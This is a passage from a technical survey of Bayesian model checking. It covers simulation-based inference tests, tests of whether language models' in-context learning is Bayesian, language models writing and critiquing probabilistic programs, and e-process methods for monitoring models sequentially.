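This is Box's overall check with a learned density, so it tests the prior and the simulator together. Like any test that flags only low densities, it can't detect data whose density is suspiciously high, such as the blank image.

In their first experiment, Chatha and colleagues simulated the early course of 1,000 epidemics in a population of 100. In the true model, infected people eventually recover, and the risk of infection rises with the number of people infected. They tested this model and four alternatives on every epidemic, with a correction for multiple tests. These are the shares of epidemics for which each model triggered an alarm:

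| Model tested | 10% level | 5% level | 2.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Constant risk of infection | 42.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| No recovery | 42.4% | 41.9% | 41.4% |
| Recovered people can lose immunity | 8.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Incubation period before people become infectious | 39.4% | 35.1% | 32.4% |

The false-alarm rates are acceptable, but the test misses each wrong model in most epidemics. The low detection rate for loss of immunity is not a serious failure, because the curves are almost the same as in the true model if immunity fades slowly. For the constant-risk and no-recovery models, the stricter threshold hardly lowers the detection rate, which suggests that about two in five epidemics were nearly impossible under these models and most of the others looked ordinary. If so, a looser threshold would help little.

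Comparing models by their posterior predictive error was worse and never selected the true model. It favoured the constant-risk model in 90% of trials and the no-recovery model in the other 10%. The true model's predictions varied more, which increased its average squared error.

In a second experiment, the data were the final numbers of infected people in five age groups. The test rejected a model with equal susceptibility in 49.5% of 1,000 trials when susceptibility differed by age, and in 1.4% when it was equal.

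Analysts can also test for particular distortions. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*, add many possible distortions to simulated data, test for each one, and combine the results. Suppose an epidemic curve consists of 20 independent normal values, and the real process raises one of them by four standard deviations. Testing each value separately, with a Bonferroni correction, detects this 84% of the time, while an exact density test detects it 65% of the time. If a shift of the same Euclidean length is spread evenly over all 20 values, the separate tests' detection rate falls to 29%, while the density test's stays at 65%. Both methods have a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

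Ward and colleagues include the distortion in the inference by giving each summary its own error, which is usually close to zero but can be large, and estimating these errors together with the parameters. Chatha and colleagues note that this requires assuming a distribution for the errors, which is hard to justify unless the summaries are chosen by hand.

### Summaries that discard the evidence

A summary network trained only to estimate parameters can discard information that doesn't help with that task. Suppose an analyst trains one on simulated sequences of twenty independent coin tosses, with a uniform prior for the probability of heads. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic, so an ideal network can reduce the sequence to that number. Ten tails followed by ten heads then give the same summary as a well-mixed sequence with ten heads, and no test on the summary can distinguish them.

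A distance test has its best chance of detecting the machine's repetition when all twenty tosses match. This happens 13.5% of the time for the machine that repeats itself nine times in ten, but also 9.5% of the time under the analyst's model, so the test is barely better than chance. In terms of Evans and Moshonov's factorisation, the summary network keeps the part of the data that can reveal a conflict with the prior and discards the part that can reveal a wrong likelihood.

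Summaries chosen by hand can have the same effect. Chatha and colleagues also analysed a 1971 influenza epidemic on the island of Tristan da Cunha, in which 273 of 284 islanders fell ill and 92 had two attacks. They compared six explanations of the second attacks with a baseline model in which nobody can be infected twice. Because density estimation is difficult in many dimensions, they averaged the 59 daily counts over three-day windows, which left 20 numbers. After correction for multiple tests, the density test rejected none of the seven models at the 5% level, not even the baseline, although the record of who fell ill twice refutes it. The relative comparison strongly favoured five of the other models over the baseline, but it can't show whether any of those five is adequate.

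Richer summaries reveal more faults, but they also require the simulator to reproduce more details accurately. Pierre and colleagues used 3,677 coefficients that describe how galaxies cluster at different scales. Parallel analyses of the same galaxies with other summaries had found no signs of misspecification, and Pierre and colleagues suspect that the tests in those analyses may have been too weak to detect any.

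They also used a diagnostic that needs no real data. They applied the trained networks to 1,500 catalogues from two alternative simulation pipelines, which identify clumps of dark matter differently. The estimates of how unevenly matter is distributed were biased, so they depended on simulator details that cosmologists have not settled.

Pierre and colleagues then removed the coefficients on which related simulators disagreed, and learned a transformation that moved the real observation back into the range of the simulations. Afterwards the networks agreed much better, and the estimates were consistent across the pipelines. This is a reasonable way to avoid extrapolation, but it also removes the evidence that first revealed the problem. Testing whether the transformed observation falls within the range of the simulations can't show that the simulator is right, because the transformation was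 designed to put it there. Agreement across the pipelines is better evidence, but only about faults that they don't share.

### A wrong model or a poor approximation?

Deistler and colleagues say that when simulations from the approximate posterior don't resemble the real data, the cause may be too little training data or a misspecified simulator. Simulations can also match the data perfectly when the posterior's uncertainty is badly wrong, for example when the network returns only the single best-fitting parameter value.

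Analysts can look for errors in the network by testing it on simulated data, for which the model is right by construction. They draw a parameter from the prior, simulate a data set, and record whether the network's intervals contain the parameter. Over many repetitions, 90% intervals should contain it 90% of the time. If they don't, the approximation is inaccurate. A network that passes this test may still fail on real data. The network that added a tenth of the excess standard deviation would pass, since its mistake is negligible on simulated data. A network that always returned the prior, whatever the data, would also pass.

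A poor approximation can cause a false alarm, depending on how the check builds its reference distribution. The aggregated check compares replicated data with held-out data, and only the replicated data have passed through the networks, so any distortion by the networks counts as misfit. Suppose the generator's average is wrong by 5% of a standard deviation. A two-sided test at the 5% level then raises an alarm 8% of the time with 100 held-out observations and 61% of the time with 2,000, although the error may be too small to matter.

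Neural evidence estimation avoids this problem, because the same flow computes the density of the real and the simulated data. If the model is right and the comparison uses simulations held out of training, the real data set is equally likely to have any rank among them. So a badly trained flow reduces the power of the test but doesn't raise its false-alarm rate. A badly trained flow does affect comparisons between models, because underestimating one model's density tenfold makes that model look ten times less plausible. Chatha and colleagues therefore train a classifier to tell real simulator output from samples of the flow. For the influenza models, they required its accuracy to be at most 60%, where 50% is chance.

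The same idea works for posterior predictive checks. The recalibration of Hjort and colleagues takes little computation with a trained network, which can quickly return a posterior for every simulated data set. If the network computes the p-values for both the observed and simulated data, its errors affect both, so a discrepancy between them points to a problem with the prior or the simulator.

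## Can language models be checked, or check other models, this way?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after a given text. If a prompt lists several film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, the model will usually label the next review correctly without being retrained. This is called in-context learning. On a popular Bayesian reading, the examples in the prompt are the data, the task behind them is the unknown parameter, and the model's output follows a posterior predictive distribution. If that is right, posterior predictive checks should work on language models too, except that nobody has written down the likelihood or the prior, and an analyst can observe only the predictions.

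### The martingale property

Data are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. For such data, exact Bayesian predictions have the martingale property: given the first n examples, the next example has the same distribution as any later one,

p(z_{n+1} = z | z₁, …, z_n) = p(z_{n+k} = z | z₁, …, z_n)

for all n, k and z. To test this, the analyst lets the model generate the examples in between and averages its later predictions over many such continuations. The average shouldn't move, because examples that the model made up contain no new information.

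After six heads in ten tosses, the textbook coin model with a uniform prior gives the next toss a 7/12 chance of heads. If the model generates that toss itself, the chance of heads on the toss after it becomes 8/13 after a head and 7/13 after a tail. Weighted by the probabilities of a head and a tail, 7/12 and 5/12, these average to 7/12 again.

This model has the martingale property but is wrong about the machine that produces runs. The correct predictor for that machine doesn't have the property, since after a head it gives a 90% chance of heads on the next toss and 82% on the toss after that. Testing for the property shows whether predictions are consistent with some Bayesian model of exchangeable data, but that model may be wrong.

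Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a drug trial to explain why violating the martingale property matters. The trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. The company asks a language model to generate the other 50 results and uses the completed trial to decide whether to continue. If the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it generates that patient's result first or last.

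Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all since superseded. The prompts contained coin tosses, normally distributed measurements or short patient records. They measured whether the average drifted as the model generated more values, and whether earlier generated values predicted later changes. They compared both results with the range expected from a reference Bayesian model.

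With 50 tosses in the prompt, most models stayed within that range for 25 generated tosses, although GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Models left it more often over 100 generated tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with normal measurements, and both models tested on patient records also failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The long continuations are weaker evidence than they look because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step would do so in 22% of continuations of length 25 and in 63% of those of length 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mostly on short continuations.

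### Letting the model complete its own data set

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, found a way to run a posterior predictive check without access to a parameter. A language model has no explicit θ to draw from the posterior, but a long data set generated from a single θ contains nearly all the information about it, so a long data set can stand in for a posterior draw. Their procedure is:

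1. Put n real examples in the prompt and let the model add examples one at a time until there are N.
2. With all N examples in the prompt, generate n more, each independently of the others. These are the replicated data.
3. Compute the discrepancy, which is the average negative log-probability per token given the N examples, for the replicated data and for held-out real examples.
4. Repeat this M times. The generative predictive p-value is the share of repetitions in which the replicated data have at least as large a discrepancy as the real data.

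A small p-value means that the real examples are less likely under the model than the ones it generates. Jesson and colleagues prove that the p-value equals the posterior predictive p-value if the completed data set is infinitely long. The proof assumes that the model's predictions come from a Bayesian model whose parameter could be determined from an infinite data set. They leave analysis of the error from stopping at a finite N to future work. The theorem requires long completions, but the results of Falck and colleagues suggest that language models stop behaving like Bayesian models when completions are long. In the language experiments, Jesson and colleagues added only ten examples.

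Those experiments used Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks. Llama 2 was good at classifying film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic, but it did little better than chance when judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another. The experiments used the p-value to predict whether a model could do a task, and a value below the threshold counted as a prediction that it could not. With 4 to 64 examples in the prompt, these predictions were better than chance for Llama 2 at all five thresholds tried, from 0.01 to 0.5.

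Jesson and colleagues also trained smaller models from scratch on numerical functions and on images of house numbers, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. The p-value again predicted better than chance whether a model could do a task. A version that skips step 1 to save computation raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the tasks that the model couldn't do. On the numerical tasks, low p-values from the full version were also associated with larger prediction errors, so a low p-value could indicate that the prompt contained too few examples.

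Beating chance on four language tasks is a modest result. These experiments used M = 20, so the p-value changes in steps of 0.05, and thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 give the same decisions. The image test also avoided the problem with likelihoods that Nalisnick and colleagues found, because its model was trained on house numbers and the unfamiliar images were animals and vehicles.

It is also unclear how a low p-value relates to ability. Suppose a model gives each answer to the medical questions a probability of 50%. It will be wrong half the time, but the real answers are as probable as the ones it generates, so a check on the answers alone would not detect a problem. The discrepancy averages over every token in an example, and most of those tokens belong to the questions. A low p-value may therefore mean that the text of the questions is unfamiliar to the model, which is a useful warning but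 doesn't show that the model can't compare the questions.

### How close to Bayesian are the predictions?

How far the p-value can be trusted depends on how closely the language model's predictions match Bayesian ones. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models cannot be exactly Bayesian, because their predictions change when the same examples are reordered. They measure how much accuracy is lost as a result. After 256 binary examples, predictions from Qwen2.5 7B, mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution, needed on average 0.020 more bits per symbol than exact Bayesian predictions, and those from the 14B version needed 0.011 more. With few examples, the predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies.

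A forecaster would incur an excess of 0.020 bits by saying 58% when the exact answer is 50%. That error hardly matters for a single prediction, but it is large compared with the exact posterior's uncertainty about the rate, which is only about three percentage points after 256 examples. If the excess stayed the same for a thousand predictions, the Bayesian reference would be expected to assign the data about a million times the probability that the language model does. The excess was larger on harder tasks. When the 7B model had to continue a list of number pairs related by a straight line, it was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100.

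Transformers, the kind of network behind these language models, can do better when they are trained for this. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained small transformers on sequences drawn from a known prior and likelihood. They let each network complete its prompt many times and computed the parameter from every completed sequence, much as in step 1 above. For a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the distribution of the share of ones in the completed sequences closely matched the exact posterior (mean 18%, standard deviation 6 percentage points). With an empty prompt, it recovered the uniform prior. The method also covers sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, like the tosses that come in runs.

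Even such a network can end up with a different prior from the one behind its training data. Aswadi and colleagues reproduce an earlier finding about networks trained on a finite list of tasks. When the list is short, the network's predictions match a prior over exactly those tasks. If the list is long enough, the predictions match a broader prior that includes tasks the network never saw, even though a prior over only the listed tasks would still be the right one for its training data.

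Everyday questions have no exact posterior to compare with, but one can still test consistency. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers left in the prompt. In their example with Llama 3.1, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

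The stable answers weren't necessarily good. On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues used the long-run frequencies. Starting the sequence with five answers from separate direct queries reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Further training against drift, combined with the five answers, lowered the gap to 0.07. Kim and colleagues conclude that consistency alone doesn't ensure calibration.

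*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to written reasoning. It regresses the change in a model's stated probability on its initial value. For a Bayesian, the slope is zero. If answers that start at 70% tend to end at 80%, and those that start at 30% tend to end at 20%, the slope is positive. The paper calls a positive slope belief entrenchment. As with the coin, a slope of zero would not show that the probabilities are right.

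### Faults in programs written by language models

Language models also write statistical models for other people's data, usually as probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program is code that specifies a likelihood and a prior, from which standard software computes the posterior. Such a program can run without errors and still assume, for example, that data with many outliers are normally distributed.

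Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, built a benchmark of 20 specifications covering 14 types of fault. Each specification pairs a correct program with a faulty one, and ten simulated data sets for each make 200 cases. The checks use three main channels:

- Posterior predictive checks compare features such as the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros, and raise an alarm if a tail probability is below 1%.
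- Sampler diagnostics show whether the random simulation explored the posterior properly.
- The held-out predictive density measures how much probability the fitted program gives to new data. It raises an alarm if the log density falls more than 0.15 per observation below that of a reference, which means about 14% less probability for a typical observation.

They also tried simulation-based calibration, which, like the interval test for neural posteriors, checks the computation on simulated data.

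| Check | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out density against the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a simple regression as reference | 68% | 2% |
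| The same, plus the best of a small library of models | 78% | 2% |
| All three channels, with the correct program known | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration flags faulty and correct programs equally often, because it tests each program only on data simulated from that program. The 88% is an upper bound because it relies on the correct program, and an analyst who had that wouldn't need the check. Without the correct program, the figure is between 62% and 78%. The predictive checks raised no false alarms, which fits their usual conservatism. Four calibrated p-values with a 1% threshold in each tail would flag up to 8% of correct programs.

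The four features would not reveal the runs in the coin tosses, because for data of zeros and ones each feature depends only on the number of heads. The benchmark does include time-ordered data, but somebody had to think of the check that detects the fault there, the correlation between successive values. Xu and colleagues list a suitable diagnostic for every fault in their catalogue, so the detection rates may not carry over to faults that nobody anticipated.

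Even among the listed faults, the checks caught only 56% of the cases in which a program ignored changing volatility and 26% of those in which it used the wrong formula to turn a linear prediction into a probability. The 2% false-alarm rate is a lower bound, because Xu and colleagues left out model families where the sampler failed even on the correct program.

They then asked language models to repair faulty programs and gave them different kinds of feedback. In one experiment, 15 models worked on planted faults that a reader couldn't spot without seeing the data. In another, nine models wrote programs from neutral descriptions, then tried to repair the misspecified ones. The share of running programs that were misspecified ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o mini.

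| Feedback to the writer | Planted faults repaired | Own faulty programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| All software tests pass | 27% | 36% |
| The program may be misspecified | 36% | 46% |
| Tests pass, plus a summary of the data | not tried | 46% |
| A general checklist for Bayesian modelling | not tried | 63% |
| A review by a language model | not tried | 71% |
| Results of the diagnostics | 46% | 84% |

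Telling the writer that all tests had passed did more harm than a bare warning, presumably because it suggested that nothing needed fixing. The diagnostics helped most when the writer could produce a remedy but hadn't used it. GPT-5.1 repaired 4 of 12 planted faults after the bare warning and 11 of 12 with the diagnostics. The last column leaves out two of the nine writers, including GPT-4o mini, which repaired 41% of its programs after the bare warning but only 18% with the diagnostics.

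### Letting a language model choose the discrepancy

A fixed list of features misses whatever its authors didn't think of, so one might ask a language model to propose discrepancies for the model at hand. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of a data set and the program meant to explain it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote candidate discrepancies as short Python functions. Ordinary code then computed a posterior predictive p-value for each one and applied a Bonferroni correction.

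Li and colleagues tried this on simulated radon measurements that depended on the floor of the house and on local uranium. The program left out the floor, and the data set included two irrelevant variables, county and soil. Of 20 proposed criticisms, five were significant at the 1% level. Four of these were that radon varied by floor, which was correct, and the fifth was that the program didn't reproduce the range of the data. When a language model instead simply wrote criticisms based on the data and the predictions, they were generic, and revisions based on them often added every available variable, including the irrelevant ones.

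A larger test paired data sets with correct models and with deliberately wrong ones, such as a normal model for heavy-tailed data. The false-alarm rate followed the chosen threshold. At any given false-alarm rate, the proposed discrepancies detected more faults than a list fixed in advance. The test used only six pairs of models and data sets, so it gives little evidence about more complicated models.

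The false-alarm rate stays under control partly because the language model proposes its discrepancies from the description and the program, before anyone compares the data with the predictions. If it chose odd features of the data and then tested those, a correction for 20 proposals would be too small, because the 20 would have been selected from many more. The same problem could go unnoticed if the data set is public and was in the language model's training data. The correction also requires more computation, because with 20 proposals and a 1% level, a single p-value must be below 0.0005, and resolving such a small value takes at least 2,000 replicated data sets.

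Other systems have no such test. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes an earlier system, Box's Apprentice, in which language models repeatedly write a program, inspect its posterior predictive fit and suggest revisions. The inspection has no stated false-alarm rate. Xu and colleagues don't report one for their reviewing model either, because they used it only on faulty programs.

*AutoStan* (2026) instead gives the program-writing model a predictive score as feedback. *RefineStat* (2025) discards programs that fail standard diagnostics and ranks the rest by how well they predict left-out observations. A predictive score is hard to dispute, but on its own it only ranks the candidate programs.

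### Does the critic share the author's omissions?

A language model that criticises a program written by itself, or by a model with similar training, may miss the same things the author missed. Suppose the author wrongly ignores the order of the data in 10% of programs, and the critic detects 80% of such faults when researchers plant them. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the author's, the fault remains in 2% of programs. If the critic overlooks order whenever the author does, it remains in all 10%. The critic would score 80% on the planted faults in both cases.

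No experiment seems to have directly tested whether language models can find their own modeling mistakes. Li and colleagues planted the faults in their experiment, so the critic had not made those mistakes itself. The closest evidence is the second repair experiment of Xu and colleagues, in which language models worked on their own programs. Given only a warning that a program might be wrong, they repaired 46% of the programs, so in many cases they could write a better statistical model than their first. That is mildly encouraging, although the warning itself prompted them to look again.

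The reviewing model led to repairs in 71% of cases and the computed diagnostics in 84%. Part of this difference could come from shared omissions, or from the reviewer seeing only the program and a summary of the data, not the results of the fit. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same information to critics that resemble the author and to critics that don't, and comparing how often each detects faults that the author made unprompted.

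Until then, it seems prudent to add checks that don't depend on what the critic thinks of, such as comparing held-out predictions with those of a library of standard models. This would work for the coin if the library contained a model in which each toss can depend on the last. In the long run, that model would predict better than the independent one by about 0.53 bits per toss. This is 0.37 nats, the unit Xu and colleagues use, and well above their threshold of 0.15.

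## How can a model check itself continuously without too many false alarms?

The checks so far assume that the analyst tests a model once, on a data set whose size doesn't depend on what the data show. People who rely on a weather forecast or a hospital's risk score will want to test it again as new data arrive each day, but every test adds another chance of a false alarm.

In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin and tested it for fairness at the 5% level after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. In 10,000 repetitions, at least one of the five tests rejected the correct model 16.5% of the time. If the tests went on forever, a false alarm would be certain. Testing at the 1% level each time would keep the overall false alarm rate below 5%, but only if the analyst knows beforehand that there will be no more than five tests. Polson and Zantedeschi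 also tried an e-process, which they could check after every toss. It raised a false alarm in 3.1% of repetitions.

### Betting against the model

An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the model is right. We can think of it as the payoff from betting one unit against the model, at odds that give the bettor no advantage if the model is right. In that case, the probability of a payoff of 20 or more is at most 1/20, because otherwise the expected payoff would exceed 1.

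An e-process is a running version, E_t, whose expected value under the model is at most 1 whenever the analyst stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data. To build one, the analyst needs a rival model. Let p be the probability that the model under test gives to each observation just before it arrives, and q the probability from the rival. The e-process starts at 1, and each observation x multiplies it by q(x)/p(x), so that

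E_t = product over s = 1, …, t of q(x_s | earlier data) / p(x_s | earlier data)

If the model under test is right, each outcome x occurs with probability p(x), so the expected value of each factor is

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1

The bettor's wealth E_t therefore neither grows nor shrinks on average. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that such a process rarely becomes large at any time:

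Pr{ E_t ≥ 1/α for some t } ≤ α

To see why, suppose the bettor quits as soon as the wealth reaches 20, or after T observations if it hasn't by then. No quitting rule makes a fair game favourable, so the expected wealth on quitting is at most 1. If the wealth reaches 20 with probability P, the expected wealth is at least 20P, so P is at most 1/20. This holds for every T, so an analyst who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

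### How long detection takes

Suppose a model says that a coin is fair, but it lands heads 60% of the time, and the rival model has the correct 60%. Each head multiplies the wealth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each tail by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 = 0.020

per toss, using natural logarithms. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model. To reach 20, the logarithm has to grow to log 20 = 3.0, which takes about 150 tosses. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000 and the alarm takes about 340 tosses, so a fiftyfold stricter threshold only multiplies the delay by 2.3.

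Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) prove in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that the relative error of this approximation, the log threshold divided by the divergence, shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. The approximation gives only the average delay, and in the example with the 5% level, the delay has a standard deviation of about 120 tosses. An ordinary one-sided test after exactly 150 tosses would detect the bias about 80% of the time, so the e-process is not much slower, and the analyst can continue it if there is no alarm by then.

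Larger faults take far fewer tosses to detect. For the machine that repeats its previous result nine times in ten, a rival model with that repetition rate multiplies the wealth by 1.8 at each repeat and by 0.2 at each switch. The logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.37 per toss on average, so an alarm takes about eight tosses. In the sequence of ten tails then ten heads, the wealth passes 20 at the seventh toss.

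### Betting on the wrong fault

A badly chosen rival doesn't affect the bound on false alarms, but it can slow or prevent detection. The average growth in log wealth per observation is the divergence from the truth to the model minus the divergence from the truth to the rival. The wealth therefore grows in the long run only if the rival is closer to the truth than the model is.

If the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the rival assigns heads a probability of 55%, the alarm takes about 200 tosses instead of 150. A rival probability of 80% is also on the correct side of one half, but the wealth then shrinks in the long run, and fewer than a third of runs ever produce an alarm. With a rival probability of 40%, an alarm almost never occurs.

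An analyst who doesn't know the size of the bias can average the wealth over all possible rivals. With a uniform distribution over the rival's probability of heads, the average after h heads in t tosses is

E_t = 2^t / ( (t + 1) × C(t, h) )

where C(t, h) is the number of sequences of t tosses with h heads. This is the ratio between the textbook coin model and the fair coin. The alarm for the 60% coin then takes roughly 250 tosses, but the same process also detects a bias of any other size in either direction.

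### When the model has unknown parameters

So far p has been a single known distribution. A Bayesian model with an unknown parameter also gives a single probability to each next observation, by averaging over the parameter. The likelihood ratio against this average is a valid e-process, but Polson and colleagues point out that its guarantee applies to data from the prior predictive distribution. It needn't hold for each value of the parameter.

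For example, suppose the model under test is a coin model with a uniform prior on θ, the rival model fixes θ at 0.5, and the coin is in fact fair. The likelihood is right, because it includes θ = 0.5. But after t tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, the wealth is about 0.8√t, so it reaches 20 after about 630 tosses, and an alarm is eventually certain. This doesn't violate Ville's inequality, because the uniform prior gives zero probability to an exactly fair coin. It is still a false alarm for anyone who wants to test only the likelihood.

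Dixit and Martin (2024), in *Anytime valid and asymptotically efficient inference driven by predictive recursion*, use a stricter ratio that protects against false alarms at every parameter value:

E_t = q(x₁, …, x_t) / ( max over θ of p(x₁, …, x_t | θ) )

The proof is that, whatever the true θ is, the maximized likelihood is at least p(x₁, …, x_t | θ), so E_t is at most the likelihood ratio against the true θ, to which Ville's inequality applies. The analyst can fit θ after seeing the data, but must fix the rival's prediction for each observation before it arrives. If the analyst could also fit the rival afterwards, the best-fitting coin would give the result of a single toss a probability of 1, and the ratio against a fair coin would be 2 whichever way it landed.

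This protection makes detection slower. In the sequence of ten tails and ten heads, the ten tails are no longer evidence of runs, because a coin that always lands tails explains them even better. The ratio passes 20 at the fourteenth toss instead of at the seventh, as it does under the fair-coin model.

Dixit and Martin use a flexible mixture of distributions as the rival, and a fast algorithm updates the mixture after each observation. They prove that if the observations are independent, the long-run growth rate of the wealth is, to a first approximation, the best that such a mixture can achieve.

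### Models that allow a set of distributions

Some models specify only a range for each probability. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) studies such models of how an autonomous agent's surroundings respond to its actions. The true probabilities may change from step to step within their ranges. A bet is then fair only if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution the model allows.

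In their main example, an agent moves left or right along a line. Under the model, it reaches the intended cell with a probability between 65% and 85% and otherwise slips the other way. The model omits a wind that raises the chance of ending up to the right by 20 percentage points, so a move to the right actually succeeds 95% of the time. A bet on such a move could multiply the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. Under the model, its expected payoff is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. If the agent always moves right, this bet leads to an alarm after about 67 steps.

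The analyst can find better bets by guessing the true distribution, finding the closest distribution the model allows, and using the ratio of the guess to that distribution as the payoff. If the guess is 95%, the closest allowed value is 85%, and the alarm takes about 59 steps to go off. If the guess lies within the allowed range, the ratio is always 1, so the analyst neither gains nor loses.

The analyst has to learn the true distribution from the data, and what the bets can depend on makes a large difference. For a line of 13 cells and an agent that chooses left 90% of the time, Kurečka and colleagues report these average delays:

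| What the bets depend on | Steps until an alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities, known in advance | 130 |
| The agent's position and the predicted probabilities | 350 |
| The predicted probabilities alone | 1,200 |
| Each cell and action separately | 2,100 |

Learning separately for each cell is slow because the wind is the same everywhere. Bets that depend only on the predicted probabilities can miss the fault entirely if the agent chooses left and right equally often. The intended move then succeeds 95% of the time in one direction and 55% in the other, which averages to 75%, the middle of the predicted range.

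Kurečka and colleagues also compared methods on 925 combinations of environments and models. When the model was right, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case. When it was wrong, they considered only the runs in which bets based on the true probabilities raised an alarm. A mixture of 300 betting rules missed 5.0% of these runs, while an earlier method based on predicted probabilities missed 15.8% and one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%. When an agent moved on a grid, bets that used its coordinates detected nearly twice as many faults as the general mixture, but the researchers already knew that position mattered.

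### Monitoring many discrepancies at once

An analyst who suspects several faults can run an e-process for each and average them. The average is itself an e-process, so the threshold stays at 20. Unlike the correction for tests at many nodes of a graph, this doesn't require the analyst to know how the tests are correlated. The average of K e-processes is at least 1/K times the largest, so not knowing which fault to expect adds at most log K to the log evidence required. With 156 e-processes, the alarm for the 60% coin would take about 400 tosses instead of 150. Doubling the number of e-processes would add only about 34 more.

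Kazlauskaite (2026), in *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems*, applies this to physical models whose inputs scientists have to infer from measurements, for example the friction beneath an ice stream from the speed of its surface. If the fitted model is right, the residuals (the differences between measurements and predictions) are pure noise with a known standard deviation σ. Each rival says that the residuals follow a certain wave or curve in space, with mean μ(x) at location x. A residual r at that location multiplies the rival's wealth by

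exp( (2rμ(x) − μ(x)²) / 2σ² )

Kazlauskaite used 13 shapes at 12 strengths each, which makes 156 rivals. In three simulated problems with a wrong model, the e-process detected the fault in every run:

| Problem | Measurements available | Median number used before the alarm | False alarms with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion in one dimension | 501 | 44.5 | 0.5% |
| Slow viscous flow | 200 | 19 | 2% |
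| Ice stream | 200 | 37 | 1% |

A common rule of thumb is to accept a model if its typical residual is below 1.5σ, but the wrong model passed this test in at least 99% of runs. In the ice-stream problem, that model overestimated ice flow at the end of the stream by 36%.

The delay for the diffusion problem agrees with the earlier approximation. The typical error was 0.57σ, so a rival with exactly the right shape would gain 0.57²/2 = 0.16 per measurement. It has to gain log 20 + log 156 = 8.0, which takes about 50 measurements.

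In the ice-stream problem, a sequential test based on the size of the residuals was faster than the e-process, needing a median of 31.5 measurements, although its thresholds were only approximate. The e-process also depends on the list of shapes. The ice-stream model left out a wave of the third frequency, but fitting the other parameters absorbed part of the error, and what remained looked like a wave of the fifth frequency. When Kazlauskaite removed the fourth and fifth frequencies and the cubic curve from the list, the detection rate fell from 100% to 25%.

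An error in σ is more dangerous because it can invalidate the guarantee. When Kazlauskaite assumed a value 20% too low, the false-alarm rate rose to 23.5%, and when the assumed value was half the true one, it rose to 94.5%. At twice the true value there were no false alarms, but the median delay rose from 49 to 247.5 measurements. An analyst unsure about the noise should therefore overestimate it.

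### Faults that begin late

An ordinary e-process is slow to detect a change that comes after the model has been right for years, because the analyst has been losing bets against the model all that time. Suppose the coin is fair for 1,000 tosses and then starts to land heads 60% of the time. When the change happens, the logarithm of the wealth from betting on 60% has typically fallen to about −20, and it takes about 1,160 more tosses to recover and reach the threshold.

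The remedy is to hold some of the initial money back. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, divides it among bets that start at every possible time, with a share of

w_t = 1 / ( t(t + 1) )

for the bet that starts at time t. These shares add up to 1. If e_t is the factor by which the latest observation multiplies any running bet, the total wealth is

M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + w_t)

so the analyst doesn't have to keep track of each bet separately. Ville's inequality still holds. In the coin example, the alarm now takes at most about 840 tosses after the change, because the bet that starts at the right time begins with only a millionth of the money. If the change came after a million tosses, the alarm would take at most about 1,500, whereas the ordinary e-process would need about another million.

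### Two kinds of guarantee

Under a lifetime bound, an analyst who monitors a correct model forever has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The drawback is that later faults take longer to detect, because that 5% is spread over an unlimited number of checks.

The alternative is to bound the average time until a false alarm. The analyst can put a full unit into a new bet at every step:

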